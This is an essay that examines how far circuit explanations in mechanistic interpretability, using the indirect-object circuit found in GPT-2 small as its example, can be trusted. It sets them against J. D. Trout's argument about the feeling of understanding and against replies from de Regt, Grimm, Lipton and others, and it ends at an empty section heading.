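# When circuit explanations of neural networks feel more certain than the evidence allows

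## Circuit explanations and the feeling of understanding

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts inside the network that produce it. Developers design how a network learns, but nobody designs the method the trained network uses to solve a given problem, so researchers try to recover that method afterwards. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's name to the researcher Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 to distinguish the new work from pictures that highlight which pixels influenced an image classifier.

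Much of this research produces circuit explanations, which typically list internal parts of a network, name each part's function, diagram the connections between them, and describe in a few sentences how they work together. Reading one often makes people feel that they understand. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Whether his argument holds for circuits depends on what a circuit explanation contains and how researchers test it. A good example is the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards.

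### What a transformer language model computes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The model first turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change with the text.

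Each layer contains multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the list at each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, which determine how much information the head takes from each. When a weight is large, researchers say that the head "attends" to that token. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this addition lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from individual components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

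### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a small part of the network that, on its own, still does most of what the full model can do on a task, and they note that the result depends on the search and scoring methods. Their definition covers the parts and their score, but not what each part does. The circuit story is the verbal explanation of what each part does and how the parts work together. This story can be wrong even when the circuit scores well.

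In ablation, the simplest test, the researcher removes a component's contribution and observes how the output changes. Setting the contribution to zero is crude because later components may rely on its usual value as a baseline, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the contribution with its average over many sentences. This removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head passes on, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name.

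Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on an ordinary prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and an altered one that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations from both. The researcher then reruns one prompt, replaces a chosen activation with its value from the other, and measures how far the answer moves between "Rome" and "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting altered values into the ordinary run shows which components the model needs to keep giving its answer, while putting ordinary values into the altered run shows which ones are enough to bring the answer back. These results can differ. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who only removes heads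 one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates components that represent the person, but misses any that represent the fact that the answer is a country.

### The indirect object identification circuit

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. That percentage compares only two names, and the average probability of the right name was 49%. In *Reading Task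 Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model gets 79.7% of that paper's prompts right, so even whether the model can do this task depends on the scoring.

To find the circuit, the team worked backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another along a chosen route. The altered sentences kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, so they had no right answer. When patching a head noticeably changed the logit difference, the team studied what the head attended to, named it, and looked for the heads that fed into it. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. Their explanation has three steps: identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice (John), and output the one that remains (Mary).

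For each class the team had some measurements and a proposed job.

| Class (heads) | What Wang and colleagues measured | The job they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token (2) | On random text, attend mainly to the preceding token | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word |
| Duplicate Token (3) | Two of the three attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, on random text too | Detect the repeated name and pass on its position |
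| Induction (4) | Two of the four attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and help continue repeated random sequences | Signal the repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition (4) | Attend from the last word to the second "John" (average weight 0.51); patching them raises the Name Movers' attention to the first "John" | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover (3) | Attend to "Mary" (average weight 0.59); in a copying test, rank the input name in the top five over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head | Copy the remaining name to the output |
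| Negative Name Mover (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Perhaps hedge against costly mistakes |
| Backup Name Mover (8) | Take over after ablation of the Name Movers | Stand in for the Name Movers |

A reader could accept every measurement here and still dispute the job assigned to a head, and some jobs have better support than others. The Name Movers' job is well supported because the team tested their copying separately from their attention. The team describes its hedging explanation for the Negative Name Movers as speculation. It also says it chose the Backup Name Movers arbitrarily, taking the heads outside every other class whose effect passed a 2% threshold. Four of them behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and one mostly copies "John", the wrong answer.

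The induction heads are the most instructive case because their name came from earlier work, where it meant heads that continue a repeated pattern. After A B and then A again, such heads raise the score of B. In this circuit, the heads apparently supply the position of the first "John" instead. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how they do this, and they list further checks that they lacked time to run on these heads and the Duplicate Token Heads.

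The team then tested the 26 heads as a set, against three criteria.

Faithfulness, in this paper, means that the circuit performs about as well as the whole model. When the team mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. That is a good score if the measures are at all comparable, since Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. But the 87% covers only attention heads. The test left every MLP intact, and the three-step story does not include MLPs. When the team ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, meaning that the model now favoured "John".

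Completeness means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete because the model may have two routes to the same answer, and the circuit needs only one to reproduce it. To test for completeness, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared what was left. If the circuit is complete, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit C, where M is the full model and F is the average logit difference. The discrepancy was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for a set that made it as large as possible, adding one head at a time, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). The paper acknowledges that the circuit failed this test, which was its hardest.

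Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. Every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

A simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but both did about equally badly under the harder search.

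The best evidence for the story itself may be a prediction. If the model rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" should lead it to make more mistakes. When the team inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This result tests the claim about repetition, whereas the faithfulness score would have been the same whatever labels the heads were given. The success is still modest, because the team concedes that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, and later work, summarised by Makou and colleagues, found harmless inputs on which the circuit fails.

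### Understanding, feeling and justification

Understanding the mechanism in the story of Mary and John is different from feeling that one understands it, and both are different from being justified in accepting the account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that standard, a reader could show understanding by, for instance, predicting what the extra sentence about Mary would do. But a reader can feel that they understand as soon as they finish the three-step story, before they have predicted anything. Whether they are justified in accepting the account depends on the evidence they have.

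Truth, evidence and understanding can each occur without the others. A lucky guess about a mechanism may be right without any evidence to support it. An account may also be well supported but false. Barez and colleagues warn that several competing explanations can fit all the observations, even after extensive reverse engineering. A solid result can also be hard to understand. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets of heads that made their circuit fail the completeness test, which mixed heads from several classes.

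People may mistake the feeling of understanding for justification. Barez and colleagues criticize researchers for often showing how understandable an explanation is while paying less attention to whether it matches the network, which rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful". According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), small choices in a patching experiment can produce very different results that look equally plausible, which can make practitioners overconfident. Both passages raise a concern without measuring anyone's confidence.

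Measuring overconfidence requires calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in their answers, about 70% of those answers are correct. The overconfidence gap is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* (2026) computed this gap for people solving puzzles.

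Suppose a reader of the circuit explanation answers ten yes-or-no questions about what GPT-2 small will do after various ablations. The reader is 90% sure of five answers and gets three of them right, and is 70% sure of the other five and gets four right. Mean confidence is 80% but only 70% of the answers are correct, so the reader is overconfident by 10 percentage points on average. This average understates the problem because the reader was 30 points overconfident on the surest answers and 10 points underconfident on the rest, and these errors partly cancel. The calibration score in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a study of number sense and probability judgments, avoids the cancellation by squaring each group's gap before averaging over all the answers. Here the score is (5 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.05, where zero would be perfect.

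One of the ten questions might be whether ablating all three Name Movers badly damages the model's performance. Someone relying on the three-step story would probably answer yes. Wang and colleagues tried it and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the Backup Name Movers. A claim such as "The S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from John" has to be turned into predictions like this one before anyone can mark it right or wrong. It also matters who answers the questions, since a newcomer's gap after ten minutes with a diagram is weak evidence about the gap of the people who ran the experiments.

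Circuit explanations come as tidy stories, which could plausibly widen the gap between how sure people are of them and what the tests support. The story about Mary and John fits in a sentence and leaves out the MLPs, backup heads and negative heads. It also supplies a causal mechanism, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that psychologists have found people prefer explanations that do.

Circuit explanations also rely on named motifs, which are recurring components with a functional name, such as "induction head". A name lets researchers apply a finding from one network to another, but it may also lead people to believe more about a component than anyone has measured in the new network.

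Circuit explanations also come with attractive visualisations: wiring diagrams, plots of attention weights and, for image models, feature visualisations, which are images synthesised to activate a chosen unit strongly. It matters whether these pictures improve people's predictions about the network or only raise their confidence in those predictions.

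## Trout's argument that the feeling of understanding is not evidence

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues mainly against other philosophers of science. Many of them held that explanations aim at understanding, and some tied understanding to knowledge of mechanisms. Wesley Salmon, for example, wrote that to understand the world "we must expose its inner workings", which is close to the aim of circuit research. Trout objects that these philosophers hardly describe what understanding is. He thinks they therefore rely on the ordinary idea that people understand something when it makes sense to them, and so treat the feeling of understanding as a sign of a good explanation.

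Trout describes the feeling of understanding as "just a kind of confidence" that one has adequately answered a question. His argument relies heavily on this description, because nearly all his experimental evidence is about confidence.

### The argument in steps

The paper has no numbered premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People, including scientists, use the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is right, and they may stop looking for other explanations once they have it.
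2. The feeling comes in part from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, which is the tendency to believe, once one knows an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Both biases operate whether or not the explanation is true.
3. The feeling is not necessary for a good explanation.
4. The feeling is not sufficient for a good explanation.
5. The feeling gives people a reason to accept an explanation only if it reliably goes together with accuracy.

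Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is not by itself a reason to accept an explanation, and that it is a valid cue only when the explanation is already accurate.

Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does harm because it can lead people to stop looking for an explanation too early. An unanswered question is uncomfortable, and a coherent story relieves the discomfort. Someone who stops at the first satisfying story never compares it with a better one, so a mistake can last a long time. Trout says only that the feeling "may" have this effect, and he cites no experiment that tests it. Roese and Vohs (2012) offer some later support in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research. They report that people often seize on the first cause that comes to mind and search no further, which they treat as a consequence of hindsight bias. That fits Trout's account, but it doesn't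 show that the feeling itself ends the search.

Trout argues that the feeling is not necessary, because people learn a great deal without noticing. In one line of experiments, participants spent several days listening to words spoken by various people. Later they recognised words faster and more accurately when the same people spoke them, without knowing they had been learning voices. This shows knowledge without the feeling, but recognising a voice is hardly an explanation. His point about experts is stronger. Scientists accept explanations from outside their specialty because they trust the specialists, and their inability to follow an explanation does not make it worse.

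Trout uses historical examples to show that the feeling of understanding is not sufficient. The physician Galen diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile, and the alchemists were sure of their theories. The astronomer Ptolemy thought it "idle to seek for causes" of why heavy objects fall towards the earth, because he took it as established that the earth was at the middle of the universe. Ptolemy is the best of these examples because he also dismissed further inquiry.

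Trout admits that others already knew the feeling of understanding sometimes misleads. His new claim is that the errors are systematic because known biases help produce the feeling, so his argument depends mostly on the psychology experiments.

### The hindsight and overconfidence experiments

The main hindsight study used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten them, to work out what they would have said. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

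Trout reports that 84% of the subjects showed hindsight bias after three to six months. In Fischhoff and Beyth's original study, that figure applies only to outcomes that the students believed had happened. For outcomes that they believed had not happened, the figure was 51%. Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased when more of the student's errors went in the predicted direction than against it, so random errors would give about 50%, and 51% indicates almost no bias. Over all outcomes and delays, about two-thirds of the students showed the bias. The 84% result still supports Trout's argument, since people usually try to explain things that happened.

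Fischhoff and Beyth also suggest how the bias could make people think they understand more than they do. Events seldom surprise someone who understands them well, so people can judge their understanding by how often events have surprised them. If they forget some of the surprises, they will rate their understanding too highly. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance and later remembers saying 50% will not learn how often the events they give a 30% chance actually happen.

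Trout leaves out another result from the study. The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except for unlikely outcomes. They later believed that 10% of the outcomes they had given a 0% chance had happened. So people are not always badly overconfident, even about world politics.

Trout relies on a 1977 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein as evidence of overconfidence. Trout says only that subjects named the most frequent cause of death in the United States, but the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes more than a hundred questions, each with two causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning. For each question, subjects chose an answer and gave the odds that they were right.

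When the subjects gave odds of 100:1 that an answer was correct, they were right 73% of the time, whereas calibrated people would have been right about 99% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000:1 and 1,000,000:1, they were right between 85% and 90% of the time, although those odds imply being right at least 99.99% of the time.

### The interview effect

Trout's other example is hiring and admissions officers, who often meet applicants in unstructured interviews. Many of them believe that they can read people well. Statistical formulas that ignore the interviews predict applicants' later performance better than the officers do. The interviews also make the officers' own predictions worse by adding irrelevant information that dilutes the useful information.

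In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, Bishop and Trout (2002) compare experts' predictions with those of formulas, which are often just weighted sums of a few measurements. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which experts and formulas had the same evidence, and found that the formulas did at least as well. Nearly every clear comparison since then has had the same result. When experts may overrule the formula, they do so too often and end up less accurate than the formula alone.

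Bishop and Trout argue that people keep interviewing anyway partly because officers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so nothing corrects their confidence. Many also accept that formulas are more accurate on average but insist that their own judgment is right in this case. A scientist could reason the same way, agreeing that satisfying explanations are often false while still trusting the one at hand.

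The interview research measures how accurate interviewers' predictions are, not how strongly they feel that they understand an applicant. Trout reasonably infers the strength of that feeling from their loyalty to interviews. The research does show that richer contact with a subject can make judgments worse, but it concerns forecasts about people, not explanations of mechanisms.

### Darwin, Perrin and the value of feedback

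Trout thinks that people have had more false experiences of understanding than genuine ones, but he concedes that the feeling sometimes accompanies very secure explanations. Darwin, who found natural selection "so satisfactory" as an explanation of the facts about species, was right, and so was the physicist Jean Perrin, who wrote of his wonder at the evidence for molecules.

But Perrin felt wonder because he had compared estimates of the same molecular quantity from very different phenomena and found that they agreed. Trout quotes the passage because it describes Perrin's confidence in psychological terms, but that confidence came from a demanding test that the molecular theory could have failed. In Trout's telling, Ptolemy's confidence rested on how well the falling of heavy objects fitted what he already believed. If the feeling can come from either source, it may be more useful to ask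 what caused it than whether to trust it.

Trout makes the other concession in a footnote, where he cites a 1987 study in which Hal Arkes and colleagues eliminated overconfidence by giving people intensive, specially prepared feedback. He replies that scientists never get such training and that routine explanation looks nothing like it. That may be true of much of science, but it makes his conclusion depend on how much feedback people get. The reader in the earlier example, who answered ten questions about ablations, would get useful feedback just from learning the results.

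### Accuracy as the only standard

Trout leaves the feeling of understanding out of his own view of explanation. He holds that a good explanation is an accurate one, whether or not anyone finds it illuminating, and that explanations help science because the good ones lead to increasingly accurate theories. He compares this with eyesight, which gives people knowledge even if they know nothing about how the eye works. He does not develop the view into a full theory.

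Scientists can't check accuracy directly, so they need evidence, such as successful predictions, to choose between two explanations. Trout makes accuracy the standard but doesn't say how anyone can tell when an explanation meets it.

Trout claims that the feeling of understanding is a valid cue only where the explanation is accurate. Read literally, this claim is empty, because any cue, even a coin toss, looks valid if one counts only the cases in which it was right. Elsewhere in the paper, Trout makes a better claim, that people judge accuracy well only when they have a good theory of what they are judging.

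Some made-up numbers show how that could work. Suppose that true explanations produce the feeling 90% of the time and false ones 45% of the time. In a field where one in ten candidate explanations is true, a satisfying explanation has an 18% chance of being true (0.09 / 0.495). In a field where six in ten are true, the chance is 75% (0.54 / 0.72). People in the two fields are equally good at sensing the truth, but a smaller share of the candidates in the second field are false. On this reading the feeling is evidence in both fields, but in the first it is not nearly enough to justify belief.

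### From trivia questions to scientific explanations

Trout applies experiments about causes of death and remembered forecasts to scientists' explanations. His brief defense is that he sees no reason to think answers to why-questions differ from other answers in a way that would protect them from overconfidence. But applying the experiments to scientists requires a positive reason to think the cases are alike, and the reasons are better for some parts of the argument than for others.

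The evidence that hindsight bias affects explanations is fairly good. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is greater when the story is better, and greater for events with a straightforward causal explanation than for ambiguous ones. In one experiment they describe, an animated reconstruction of a road accident more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram. So hindsight may affect explanations even more than it affects bare facts. These results mostly concern judgments about past events, such as accidents and elections. A researcher explaining a network's behaviour has also seen the behaviour first, but these studies did not test people doing that kind of work.

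The evidence on experts is mixed. Trout cites research by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showing that physicists, economists and demographers can be overconfident about their own subjects. This research is much closer to his target than a quiz is, although the physics part concerns the values of physical constants, not explanations. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians who had learned the correct diagnosis of a case showed hindsight bias. The bias shrank but did not disappear when the physicians had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true. One meta-analysis found that experts had less hindsight bias, but a later one with more studies found no relation between expertise and the bias. Roese and Vohs conclude that the quality of feedback makes the difference. Weather forecasters and chess players find out quickly and often whether they were right, while clinical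 psychologists and political experts mostly do not.

Petri Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), also argues that scientists may overrate their understanding. He starts from experiments on ordinary people's illusion of explanatory depth, so he too is inferring that the problem extends to scientists rather than measuring it in them.

More basically, none of these experiments measured the feeling of understanding; subjects gave odds or recalled probabilities. Trout can apply the results to the feeling only because he defines it as a kind of confidence. His definition is plausible, but a person can be very sure that, say, leukemia kills more people than drowning without feeling that they understand anything.

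The experiments also do not show that confidence is worthless as evidence. Trout writes that the feeling should at least correlate positively with accuracy to count in an explanation's favour, and he argues that it does not. Yet in the experiment on causes of death, people's surest answers were also their most accurate. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100:1 and at least 85% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000:1 or more. The result is a good reason to discount people's stated confidence, but not to ignore it.

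The historical cases have a similar weakness. In his own work with Bishop, Trout criticises philosophers who support general claims about science with a few chosen episodes. Bishop and Trout say a compelling story can give readers a feeling of insight, but nobody can tell how typical the episode is without knowing how often such things happen. The same criticism applies to the cases of Galen, Ptolemy and the alchemists. One false but satisfying explanation is enough to prove that the feeling does not guarantee truth. Showing that it is an unreliable guide would require knowing how often satisfying explanations turned out false and how often unsatisfying ones did, and no one has counted.

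Trout's argument therefore supports the advice that people should not stop investigating just because an explanation feels right, and should assume they are less likely to be correct than they feel. His stronger conclusion, that the feeling is no evidence at all, goes beyond the experiments.

### Fluency and the later work

Trout repeated the warning in *The psychology of scientific explanation* (2007), where he called the feeling seductive and argued that describing understanding is partly a job for psychologists. He then became more interested in fluency, or how easily people process information. In the abstract of a talk, Trout (2010) proposed that good explanations "feel truth-y" because they are easy to take in, and that making information harder to process might dispel that feeling.

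Fluency helps explain why some explanations produce the feeling of understanding and others don't, which the 2002 paper says little about. Experiments support part of this idea. In studies that Roese and Vohs summarise, people who had to think of two explanations for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of ten. Finding ten is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had not been so predictable, even though ten explanations ought to make it look better supported. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Asking people to consider alternatives can likewise backfire if they have to come up with more than two or three, because the difficulty makes the alternatives seem far-fetched.

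The philosopher John Norton heard Trout's 2010 talk and responded in *What's a SOU worth?* (University of Pittsburgh, 2010), where "SOU" stands for "sense of understanding". He accepted that familiarity shapes taste. Physicists found Einstein's general theory of relativity hideously complicated in the 1910s, but by the 1970s the standard textbook described Newton's theory as monstrous by comparison. Norton objected, however, to Trout's use of old explanations that now seem ridiculous. He thought many of them were cogent given what people knew at the time, and that they look silly only if a good explanation has to be true. If Norton is right, some of Trout's cases show people reasoning well from bad information, and their satisfaction was not simply a product of bias.

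Trout's book *Wondrous Truths* (2016) applies his ideas about fluency to the history of science. His short summary of the book, *Start Making Sense* (2016), notes that the old theory that foul air causes disease gave people a sense of understanding, just as the theory that microbes cause it does now. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Trout compares most of the history of science to a "false climb", in which an inexperienced pilot flying in the dark without instruments may feel the plane climbing when it is heading for the ground. On his account, science took off in the seventeenth century because some people were lucky enough to hit on roughly correct theories. Explanations that fitted those theories were then more likely to be true, so the feeling of understanding became a better guide. This account gives a historical basis for the more useful reading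 of his 2002 claim.

The book also lists four conditions under which the feeling becomes reliable. The person must have the correct theory, have enough mental workspace and enough models to weigh the possible causes, balance the wish to be finished against the fact that explanation never really ends, and learn to control the excitement of a promising idea. The reviewer complains that Trout barely explains these conditions. The first is the most troublesome, because anyone who could confirm that they had the correct theory would no longer need the feeling. The advice about excitement and wanting to be finished is more practical, because people can act on it without knowing whether they are right.

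A later chapter, *Understanding and Fluency*, raises the possibility that "understanding" refers to a loose mixture of states, abilities and goals rather than one thing. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether "the" feeling of understanding is reliable. A reader's sense of grasping a diagram might deserve more or less trust than a researcher's sense of being able to predict what comes next.

The reviewer's main objection to the book is that scientists deliberately use inaccurate explanations, such as simplified models and fictions, and these seem to improve their understanding. Trout's account does not obviously allow for this. The philosopher Henk de Regt goes further, arguing that scientists have often used false theories to understand real phenomena.

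## Philosophical replies and the application to circuits

In a 2002 paper, Trout challenged every philosopher who gives understanding a role in science, and several of them replied. Henk de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, criticised the argument and defended a kind of understanding that does affect what scientists can know. Stephen Grimm and Peter Lipton defended the feeling of understanding, with qualifications. All three accept that feeling one understands differs from understanding, so the dispute is about how unreliable the feeling is and what real understanding consists of.

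### Understanding as a skill

Philosophers distrusted this feeling long before Trout's paper. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim wrote that a "feeling of empathic familiarity" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific explanation, as de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) recount in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*. Hempel thought a good explanation was a logical argument from general laws to the fact being explained. On that view, whether anyone finds the argument illuminating is a psychological question, separate from whether the explanation is good.

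In *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009), De Regt argues against Hempel and Trout that science can't reach its aims without the human side of explanation. An explanation relates a theory to a phenomenon, but understanding also requires a person who can use the theory. De Regt calls a theory intelligible when scientists value it for features that help them build models with it. Which features help depends on the scientists. Lord Kelvin thought physicists understood a subject if they could make a mechanical model of it, a test that quantum theory later made untenable. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger objected to an early version of quantum mechanics because nobody could visualise it, while Werner Heisenberg thought a theory could provide understanding without pictures.

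De Regt still rejects the feeling of understanding as evidence. He writes that "the phenomenology of understanding has no epistemic function", which is about as strong as anything in Trout. In a later paper, *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, he instead identifies understanding a phenomenon with the ability to use a theory to predict how the phenomenon will behave, and he concludes that the theory has to be intelligible but need not be true. Engineers who plot a spacecraft's course with Newton's theory of gravity understand its motion in this sense, although general relativity has replaced the theory.

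Trout answered that de Regt had misread him by ignoring his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. The two mainly disagree about truth, and their views may otherwise be closer than the exchange suggests. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* puts them at opposite ends of a spectrum, but one on which both identify understanding with what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

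That disagreement matters in practice for circuits. Suppose someone reads the three-step story about GPT-2 small and correctly predicts that an extra sentence about Mary will cause mistakes. On de Regt's later view, they have some understanding of the model, even though the story leaves out the MLPs. On Trout's view, the story is good only to the extent that it is accurate. De Regt's standard is enough for someone who only wants to know what the model does with sentences like those Wang and colleagues tried. Someone who wants to know how a model will act in untested situations needs a reason to expect the predictions to keep working, and the story's accuracy would be one.

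### When the feeling is a good guide

Grimm replied to Trout in his 2005 dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, and returned to the subject in a 2009 article, *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding*. He objects that Trout never says whose feeling of understanding is unreliable, or about what. People with cataracts see badly, but that doesn't make human vision unreliable. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens, but he was presumably right on countless ordinary occasions, such as seeing that a fire wouldn't catch because the wood was wet.

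Grimm also cites experiments. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed children a machine that lit up and played music when some objects, but not others, were placed in it. Children as young as two worked out which objects could set it off. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues showed adults pictures of three aliens with thought bubbles and asked which alien was reading the others' minds. People did quite well just by watching how the thoughts changed together, but much better when they could change an alien's thoughts themselves and see what happened to the others.

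Grimm also rejects the conclusion that the feeling is simply reliable and that Trout was wrong. These experiments removed one of the main sources of error, because toddlers have few preconceptions and nobody has firm prior beliefs about alien mind-reading. Grimm asks the reader to imagine an atheist and a believer learning of a careful experiment in which patients recovered after nuns secretly prayed for them. The atheist assumes the study was flawed, while the believer takes the result seriously. Both may be reasoning well, but one of them has a false belief that will lead to many more mistakes. Such beliefs filter out explanations, so the person may never consider the right one.

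Carelessness is another source of error. In Grimm's example, Lisa gives a remedy called Cold-Away to 100 people with colds, sees them all recover within a week, and credits the remedy. She has no comparison group, and colds go away on their own.

Grimm therefore calls the faculty behind the feeling "conditionally reliable", meaning that it works well when people have good and varied information, true background beliefs and careful habits. This is close to the more useful version of Trout's claim, which requires a good theory of the subject. Grimm's version is easier to act on, because Lisa can check whether she had a comparison group without first knowing whether Cold-Away works.

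Grimm's evidence, however, has a gap much like Trout's. The experiments measured whether people identified the right causes, and Grimm assumes that the sense of understanding comes with doing so. Nobody has counted either Ptolemy's everyday successes or the false theories that felt right.

Grimm does show that the feeling of understanding can't guarantee understanding. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski had claimed that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Grimm describes a person who finds a warm refrigerator, notices that it is unplugged, and concludes that this is why it stopped working. In fact the refrigerator had short-circuited, and someone had unplugged it for fear of fire. The explanation is coherent and rests on a true generalisation about refrigerators and electricity, but it is wrong about this refrigerator.

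### Satisfaction as an incentive and a stopping point

Lipton writes in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) that "understanding is a form of knowledge; the feeling of understanding is not", a sentence de Regt and colleagues quote. He still thinks the feeling is useful. The pleasure of an "aha" moment motivates people to look for explanations, and it may also guide them, because scientists can use it to choose the "loveliest" explanation. This guidance works only if lovely explanations are true more often than plain ones. If Grimm is right, that will hold in some fields and not in others.

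Lipton distinguishes four benefits that people get from understanding: knowledge of causes, a sense that something had to happen, a sense of what is possible, and unification. Even a false explanation can give people a sense of what is possible. A circuit explanation that turns out to be wrong could therefore still teach a reader one way that a network might find the indirect object of a sentence. The mistake would be to take it as the way that GPT-2 small does it.

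C. Thi Nguyen is more worried about the pleasure. He argues in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people use the sense of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough, which he calls a "thought-terminating heuristic". Everyone needs some such signal because nobody can investigate everything, but manipulators can exploit it. They can design a system of thought that makes things feel easy to categorise and explain, and can do this better than an honest person because they don't have to be accurate. Nguyen's two examples are conspiracy theories and the standardised measures that bureaucracies use to express what they value.

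Nguyen gives a good reason to expect that the feeling of understanding makes people stop looking too soon, which is the part of Trout's argument with the least evidence. But Nguyen's argument is also philosophical, and he doesn't measure how often this happens.

Something similar can happen with circuits without anyone being manipulative. If researchers are more likely to write up clear explanations, and readers are more likely to remember and share them, the best-known circuit explanations will be clearer than average but not necessarily truer. The bureaucratic example may also apply, since readers can take a single score such as "87% faithful" as a judgment of the whole explanation, including its labels.

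### What Trout's argument needs in order to reach circuits

Trout, de Regt, Grimm and Lipton were not writing about neural networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) do cite Trout in an interpretability paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They note that researchers tend to assume that a network's behaviour has a single correct explanation, and they trace this assumption partly to a human preference for one coherent account, citing Trout (2007) among others. They connect this preference to the need for "cognitive closure", the desire for a definitive answer. They search for incompatible explanations that pass the same tests, but they do not claim that the feeling of understanding misleads circuit researchers.

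Méloux and colleagues write elsewhere that someone might insist on a unique explanation "to provide a sense of understanding". Trout would think this a poor reason. A better one is that incompatible accounts of a mechanism may lead people to expect different results from an experiment nobody has run yet. Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the demand for uniqueness and asking only that an explanation help people predict or control the network, which is close to de Regt's position.

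The rest of the application to circuits is inferred from Trout's premises. It assumes that circuit explanations give the feeling to the people who write or read them, that hindsight bias and overconfidence help produce it there too, and that researchers' tests don't remove the resulting error. The first assumption is easy to believe, but the third is the most likely to be false.

### Reasons to expect overconfidence

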